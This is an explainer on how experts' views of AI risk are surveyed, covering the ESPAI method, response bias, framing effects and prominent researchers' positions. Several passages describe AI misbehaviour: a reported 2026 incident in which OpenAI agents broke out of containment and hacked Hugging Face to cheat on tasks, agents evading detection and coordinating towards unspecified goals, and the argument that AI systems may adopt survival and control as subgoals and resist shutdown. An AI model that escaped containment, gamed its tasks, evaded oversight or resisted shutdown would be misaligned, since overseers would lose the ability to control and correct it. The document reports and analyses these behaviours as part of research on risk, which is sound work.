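# What AI researchers think about AI risk: who they are, how they are asked, and whether concern differs by region

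## What it means to ask experts about AI risk

Expert opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) risk consists of the judgements specialists have made about the harm AI could do. The most serious question is whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, so journalists, campaigners and governments cite experts' estimates. One much-quoted estimate comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

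A survey figure on AI risk is hard to interpret without knowing which risk the respondents had in mind, who counted as an expert, and how they were asked.

### What "AI risk" covers

People already use AI to produce scams, faked intimate images and misinformation, and a biased system can treat some groups worse than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on the most capable general-purpose systems, sorts the risks into three categories. Malicious use covers intended harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making a biological weapon. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, as when a system fabricates a fact, writes faulty code, or acts against its users' wishes. Systemic risks come from the wide use of systems that may be working properly, for instance when they displace workers or when people stop checking their output.

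Loss of control is one of the malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but an incident that summer called their judgement into question. Martin's September 2026 explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. The incident probably doesn't meet the strict definition, since OpenAI could still take steps to pause training while it investigated (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

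Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, whatever the cause. A terrorist could in principle cause such an outcome with an AI-designed pathogen, even if every AI system involved followed its orders. Losing control of an AI system is not necessarily existential, since people could repair the damage. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a list of four possible causes by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: malicious use, a competitive race that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents and leaks inside organisations, and "rogue" AI that people cannot control.

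Answers about one of these risks are a poor guide to answers about another. In the paper on the 2023 ESPAI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone can hold that view and still dismiss the risk of extinction. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that a respondent finds a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

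The extinction question also covers permanent "disempowerment". Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction, though she sees some evidence that the share is low. A headline about "the risk of extinction" can therefore mislead even when the number is correct.

Some critics also object to asking the question at all. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they argue that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Their argument is about which risks deserve attention, and it gives no reason to doubt that the respondents meant their answers.

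### Who counts as an expert

The broadest definition of an expert includes anyone who publishes research on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Grace and colleagues used a version of it when they contacted people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues. The definition is transparent and hard to manipulate. It also gives someone who published a paper on scheduling algorithms the same weight as someone who trains the largest language models.

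The people who train frontier AI models work mostly at a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They see new systems months before outsiders do. Their careers, and often the value of shares they own, also depend on the technology, which makes anything they say about it harder to interpret, whether they sound worried or reassuring.

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and they are a small minority of the field. Only 10.3% of ESPAI's respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough ceiling on the share of safety specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to core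 safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

Forecasting skill is separate from expertise in AI. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions, but they need not know much about AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who do know the subject, but they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents. Kauk notes that superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of existential risk differ by roughly a factor of ten. Nobody can yet score either group's estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts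 among the field's main weaknesses.

Choosing the right kind of expert would not end disagreement about risk. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Three ways of finding out what experts think

A survey of a defined population selects people by a rule, such as "everyone who published at these conferences last year", regardless of their opinions. It can show how views are spread across that population, including among people who have barely thought about the subject, but not whether those views are right. It misleads if the people who reply think differently from those who don't reply.

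A signed statement collects the names of people who agree with a text that has already been written. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such a list can show who publicly endorses that wording, but not what share of their colleagues agree, because nobody counts the people who read the text and declined to sign.

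A selected panel is a group of experts whom somebody has chosen. For the International AI Safety Report, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts by a separate writing team. A panel can show what informed people conclude after studying the evidence and answering one another's objections, but not how common any view is in the field. The agreed text may also not match anyone's own opinion. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

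Surveys, statements and panels sometimes include the same person. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, is named among the 2023 ESPAI respondents, signed that year's most prominent statement, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. So when a survey, a statement and a panel agree, they are not fully independent evidence.

Asking a chatbot is no substitute for asking experts. In November 2026, Kauk gave ESPAI's extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training, so a reader who relies on them may think experts agree more than they do.

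### Terms for reading a survey

A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people from which it draws its invitees. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names from the six venues and ended with 18,459 working email addresses. The same question can produce different results with a different frame. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, while in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Because the polls took place in different years, the frame may not explain the whole gap.

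The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. ESPAI received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%, which is ordinary for a large survey of specialists. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who do not, an error called *non-response bias*.

Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about AI and 800 are not. If 15% of each group reply, the surveyor hears from 30 worried people and 120 unworried ones, and correctly reports that 20% are worried. If instead the worried researchers are more eager to reply, and 30% of them do so compared with 11.25% of the others, the surveyor hears from 60 worried people and 90 unworried ones. The response rate is still 15%, but the reported share of worried researchers doubles to 40%. To avoid this bias, AI Impacts doesn't mention risk in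 its invitations.

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of an effect this large and is wary of relying on it heavily. Smaller effects are routine. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing alone can change the estimated arrival date of human-level AI by ten to fifteen years.

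The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the *mean* is the arithmetic average. The two can differ widely on questions about catastrophe. If nine researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the median is the fifth answer, 5%, and the mean is about 16%. If the most worried researcher moves from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to about 19% but the median stays at 5%.

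ESPAI's real answers have much the same shape. On its general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median describes the respondent in the middle, so news reports can say that half of the researchers gave 5% or more. The mean is the probability a reader should adopt if they decide to trust one respondent picked at random without knowing which one. Neither is the true figure, and someone who quotes only one may not notice that the choice affects how alarming the survey sounds.

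### From the first survey to the warnings of 2026

- 2016: Katja Grace led the first ESPAI, among authors at two machine-learning conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome.
- 2022: The second edition of the survey drew 738 respondents and produced the same 5%.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
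- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of extinction.
- October 2023: The third ESPAI widened its frame from two venues to six and reached 2,778 researchers.
- November 2023: Governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England set in motion the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition appeared in January 2025.
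- July 2026: Staff of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and by September, Nolan reports, it had more than 1,300 signatures.
- 7 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about self-improving AI, after which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and stayed in the job, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.
- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

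## The most prominent researchers, their affiliations and their positions

The warnings of 2026 and the best-known replies to them came from a fairly small group of people. Reporters tend to call these people "leading" researchers, but the word can mean several things, and how worried the field looks depends on which meaning a reporter has in mind.

### How to pick the leaders

One way to measure prominence is to count citations to a researcher's work. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) relies on a public citation ranking when it calls Bengio the most cited living scientist in any field. Citations measure influence on research, including decades-old research, but they miss work that companies don't publish. Ranking by citations also brings in researchers with no public profile on risk. Kaiming He, for example, is rarely quoted on extinction,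 though he is the first author of an image recognition paper that Nature ranked in 2025 as the most cited of the century.

The top-ranked computer scientist may be alarmed about AI risk or dismissive of it, depending on how the ranking measures academic influence. The journal Science has described Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, as "the most influential computer scientist". Jordan, whom Cerf (2026) interviewed in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction.

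The list is much shorter if it includes only winners of major prizes. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared that year's chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins. Prizes come long after the work, and some are for work only distantly related to today's AI systems. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, won the Turing Award in 2000 for the theory of computation.

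A list of people in senior posts at frontier companies includes some who are not researchers by background, such as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was previously a start-up investor. Such a list can also change without anyone changing their mind. It lost its best-known sceptic in late 2025, when LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company. By July 2026 the people in charge of science at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines had all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so someone who looked only at senior posts might conclude that the field's leading figures no longer disagreed.

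All of these methods favour people who work in North America. A list of senior posts that included Chinese companies would add people such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who has given very few interviews.

### Why some expect a catastrophe

Hinton's main reason for concern is that an AI system works out intermediate steps for itself. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, summarises an interview in which Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton still sees a risk, because a system can't finish its task if someone shuts it down, and it can usually get more done with more control. It may therefore adopt survival and control as *subgoals*,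 even though nobody asked it to.

Safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general prediction that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Of the 111 experts who answered the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) against the usual practice of giving AI systems a fixed objective. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a system that is certain its objective is correct has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Russell proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

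Bengio relies more on what AI systems have already done. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents, in which agents tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless, until ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems that nobody knows how to control.

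Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he asked the UN Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI. He has also founded LawZero, a non-profit backed by CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, to build advanced AI that is safe by design.

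When Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, he and Jan Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to control it. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its first product will be a safe superintelligence.

Not all four of these researchers give a probability for the risks they fear. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

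### Why company leaders warn and keep building

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both asked governments for safeguards and praised what the technology could do for people.

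Amodei and Altman make weaker claims than Hinton. Amodei's is conditional on bad management, and Altman says only that something could happen, not how likely it is. A newspaper could truthfully report that all three warn of disaster and still leave readers thinking they agree on the odds.

The leaders justify carrying on first by the benefits they expect. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, with new medicines, materials and sources of clean energy. He also calls for urgent action on cyber, nuclear and biological risks. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he used that phrase to describe the year's hacks by AI agents at a summit in Dublin in October. He said today's systems aren't powerful enough to do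 major damage, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security doesn't improve.

The other half of the case is competition, because a company that slows down alone fears losing its place to a rival or to another country. Hassabis wants a US-led standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Companies would give it new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

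Bengio rejects the argument from competition because he thinks no country or company is ready to build advanced AI safely, so it does not help if the "right" one gets there first. He writes that the chief executives aren't behaving like people who believe they have a choice. Hinton told Kennedy he was glad that Anthropic talks about the dangers but not convinced that fear of China justifies pressing on. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, says in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026) that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

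Whether or not companies gain from warnings of this kind, their leaders say that the risk is real and that the companies should keep building, at a pace set jointly.

### Why the sceptics are unconvinced

The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun dismissed the danger from AI at a press event in Seoul. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Because he expects progress to come gradually in many fields, he does not think an all-powerful system can suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI with proper standards is safer than building a jet.

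The exception for mathematics and software matters a great deal because AI research consists mostly of those two things, and the fear of recursive self-improvement is a fear of AI that is good at AI research. LeCun's point about gradual progress would be a better answer to that fear, if it is correct.

Jordan told Cerf that he finds no step of Hinton's reasoning credible. As he reconstructs it, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they like and pool what the copies learn, leading to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan does not explain in the interview where each step fails. His reconstruction also omits the argument about subgoals, which depends on what a capable system would do, not on whether it works like a brain.

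Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, tried something close to Hinton's carbon dioxide scenario. In his newsletter in December 2023, he described giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a pretend function that would start a nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never called the function, however he worded the request, and suggested things like a publicity campaign instead. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by their instructions, which Hinton already grants that a really smart system would do. Ng did not test whether a system would resist being shut down in the middle of a long task.

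In a 2019 essay, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that Russell and others wrongly assume a machine could have superhuman intelligence without common sense. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. That would leave time to find faults and build defences. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but they think policies meant to prevent a speculative superintelligence could make society less resilient.

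Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a milder sceptic. He declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 ESPAI and told Scientific American that many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He wanted funding for careful analysis of each risk and benefit. He objects to guessing at the risk, a position compatible with thinking that the risk might turn out to be serious.

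Less famous experts divide in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and they think talk of catastrophe is overblown. Experts in the second see AI as an agent that may develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from one fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

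### The split among the 2018 Turing laureates

LeCun is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). All three helped to invent neural networks, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it does not.

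Hinton and LeCun largely agree about what happened in the Hugging Face incident but disagree about what was at fault. Hinton told his interviewer that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun blames badly designed containment, which he thinks competent engineers can fix. Hinton thinks the fault is that the systems care about the goal and not about people, and that a much smarter system with the same priorities would take control. Their underlying disagreement is about whether containment will keep working as the systems inside it become more capable, and this incident can't settle that because the containment had gaps.

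LeCun also has a technical reason to be calm. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. If he is right, large language models will never become the kind of AI his fellow laureates fear. That is only limited reassurance, because LeCun himself wants to build machines that can plan and act in the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed controlling such machines with basic drives that engineers hard-wire and learning can't alter. Russell's worry applies to this design, because the engineers might leave out something important.

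The two-to-one split among the laureates is also a poor guide to who is right. The three worked closely together for decades, and they won the prize for inventing a technology, which doesn't show that they can predict its effects.

### Posts and positions

Three of the people in the table work outside North America and Europe: Yao, his Tsinghua colleague Ya-Qin Zhang, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. All three joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

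Hassabis was still Google DeepMind's chief executive in July 2026, but by October The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) described him as its chair. The dates in the second column show when each person was on record as holding the post.

| Person | Post | Earlier posts | Stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto | Google, until 2023 | Told Kennedy in November 2026 that there is a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity |
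| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal; founder of LawZero (September 2026) | Founder of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | "Losing control" of AI, in The Korea Times, September 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley (2025) | Academic career | Machines with fixed objectives could escape human control, in *Human Compatible*, 2019 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence (2025) | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Superintelligence could cause extinction, in *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023 |
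| Demis Hassabis | Chair, Google DeepMind; chief scientist, Alphabet (October 2026) | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Agent hacks are "early warning shots", in The News International, October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic (September 2026) | Vice-president of research, OpenAI | A risk to humanity if people manage AI poorly, in ABC News, September 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI (September 2026) | President, Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Humanity could lose control of the future, in ABC News, September 2026 |
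| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI (July 2026) | Director of research, OpenAI | Signed *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer, Anthropic (July 2026) | Physicist, Johns Hopkins University | Signed *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines (July 2026) | Co-founder, OpenAI; researcher, Anthropic | Companies may need ways to coordinate, in *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
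| Shengjia Zhao | Chief scientist, Meta AI (July 2026) | Researcher, OpenAI | Expects "unprecedented social and safety risks", in *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Chairman, AMI Labs (October 2026) | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Not worried "at all" about extinction, in Forlini, October 2026 |
| Michael I. Jordan | Researcher, Inria, Paris (October 2026) | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Superintelligence is science fiction, in Cerf, October 2026 |
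| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI (2025) | Google Brain; chief scientist, Baidu | Could not get GPT-4 to choose mass killing, in his newsletter, December 2023 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Professor, Santa Fe Institute (2025) | Professor, Portland State University | Argued against the existential threat at the Toronto debate, June 2023 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Professor emeritus, Oregon State University | President, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Wants risk analysis in place of guesses, in Scientific American, early 2024 |
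| Arvind Narayanan | Professor, Princeton University (2025) | Academic career | Expects slow change and favours resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 |
| Andrew Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University (2024) | Professor, Princeton University | Co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2024 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor, Tsinghua University (2024) | President, Baidu | Co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2024 |
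| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Professor, Hebrew University; chief technology officer, Mobileye (2024) | Academic career | Co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2024 |

### Why names do not add up to a count

There appears to be no published count of how the most-cited AI researchers divide on existential risk. Of the twenty people named above, fourteen have signed a warning about advanced AI and six are sceptics of some kind. They are not a representative sample, because they were chosen for having said something quotable as well as for being prominent. Adding a few more sceptical professors or company founders would change the proportions considerably.

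Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, passed on an older list of prominent opinion by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements supporting some view about extreme risk or a coming "singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes uncontrollably fast. The list was a good way to show that serious scientists were worried, at a time when the press mostly quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Like the newer list, it couldn't show what share of them were worried, because it excluded anyone who had never raised the subject.

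A list of public statements leaves out researchers who have made none, and their silence is hard to interpret. Those who think the danger is remote have little reason to write about it, and some who are worried may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

Even researchers who speak publicly can be hard to classify. Pachocki and Kaplan signed a text about losing the ability to control AI, but it doesn't mention extinction. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that AI will probably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He expects roughly what Hinton fears but doesn't regard it as a catastrophe. Sorting researchers into "worried" and "not worried" would group him with LeCun, who thinks this won't happen.

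Ng and Hinton said in a joint message in June 2023 that AI scientists should reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on global warming. Nobody can tell how close the most-cited researchers are to one without a survey that asks them all the same questions. To count their positions accurately, it would need a neutral sampling frame, such as the 200 most-cited authors in machine learning.

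The views of prominent researchers can't be taken as representative of the field. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes their answers as "a very different story" from the prominent warnings of existential danger.

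## How the largest recurring survey of AI researchers works

A survey of what AI researchers think needs a list of researchers who weren't chosen for their opinions, and questions that all of them can answer. ESPAI is the longest-running attempt at such a survey. Its best-known result, a median 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad, depends on many small decisions about whom to contact, what to tell them and how to phrase the questions. Grace and colleagues document those decisions for the 2023 edition in enough detail that a reader can follow them from the email list to the published figure.

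### Recruiting the respondents

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by where they have published. For the 2016 and 2022 editions, it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 it contacted a random half of the previous year's authors. The 2023 edition added three conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics, so adding venues could by itself have changed the results. But where the team checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full group.

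In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors. It first ran a pilot to test whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The payment was generous for a survey that took the median respondent about 16 minutes.

Researchers received an announcement, then the invitation, then at least four reminders, all within three weeks in October 2023. AI Impacts reports that 8% to 9% of recipients replied to the first emails in 2022, while it gets replies from roughly 17% after several reminders.

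The invitation gives the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so researchers should be about equally likely to open the survey whether they worry about extinction from AI or dismiss the idea. Recipients may still guess the survey's focus, because the email names the team and links to earlier editions. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different logos on the emails, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The logo made no systematic difference to the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

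A survey whose respondents select themselves can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event using an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents. Small changes to the question, its multiple-choice format and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap. But people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are an unusual group, and ESPAI's recruiters try hard to avoid drawing a similar sample.

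### Splitting the questions and combining the answers

Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire. At each stage the survey software randomly picks which questions a person sees, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey short while covering dozens of topics. It also lets the team word the same question differently for different groups. Because the software assigns the wordings at random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

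In 2023, 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years. The software showed nearly all the other participants a different version, and the three versions together drew 2,637 answers, from 95% of everyone who took part. This design has confused some readers, because the 655 answers alone make it look as if more than 2,000 people skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary opinion question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, got answers from 90%.

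Date forecasts need more processing than the other answers. The main one is for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three dates, each paired with a probability. Half of them see fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see fixed dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI) and estimate the probability for each.

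The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that it can read off that person's probability for any year. It then averages the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability respondent $i$ gives to the milestone arriving by year $t$, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%, which may not match any respondent's own forecast. For example, if half of the researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive within ten years and the other half thought it impossible, $F(t)$ would reach 50% within ten years, even though no respondent gave it a 50% chance.

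Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Some hardly matter. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date by one year. AI Impacts has since reanalysed the 2023 data and released the code, so outsiders can try other choices. The extinction figures don't involve these judgement calls because they are the median and mean of the percentages respondents typed in.

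### What the extinction questions ask

The survey covers the subject twice. One question, which goes to every respondent, is about the overall impact of AI. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page where people bet on the survey's next result, reproduces the options, which range from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

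At the end of the survey, each respondent also gets one of three questions that are more directly about extinction:

- The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The loss-of-control version names a narrower cause of the same outcomes: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
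- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". It was new in 2023.

None of the three tells respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. Someone who thinks it never will can simply answer 0%.

### The answers by year

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
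| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | – |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | – |
| Overall impact "extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Overall impact "extremely bad": mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| General extinction question: median (mean) | Not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | – |
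| Loss-of-control question: median (mean) | Not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | – |
| 100-year question: median (mean) | Not asked | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | – |

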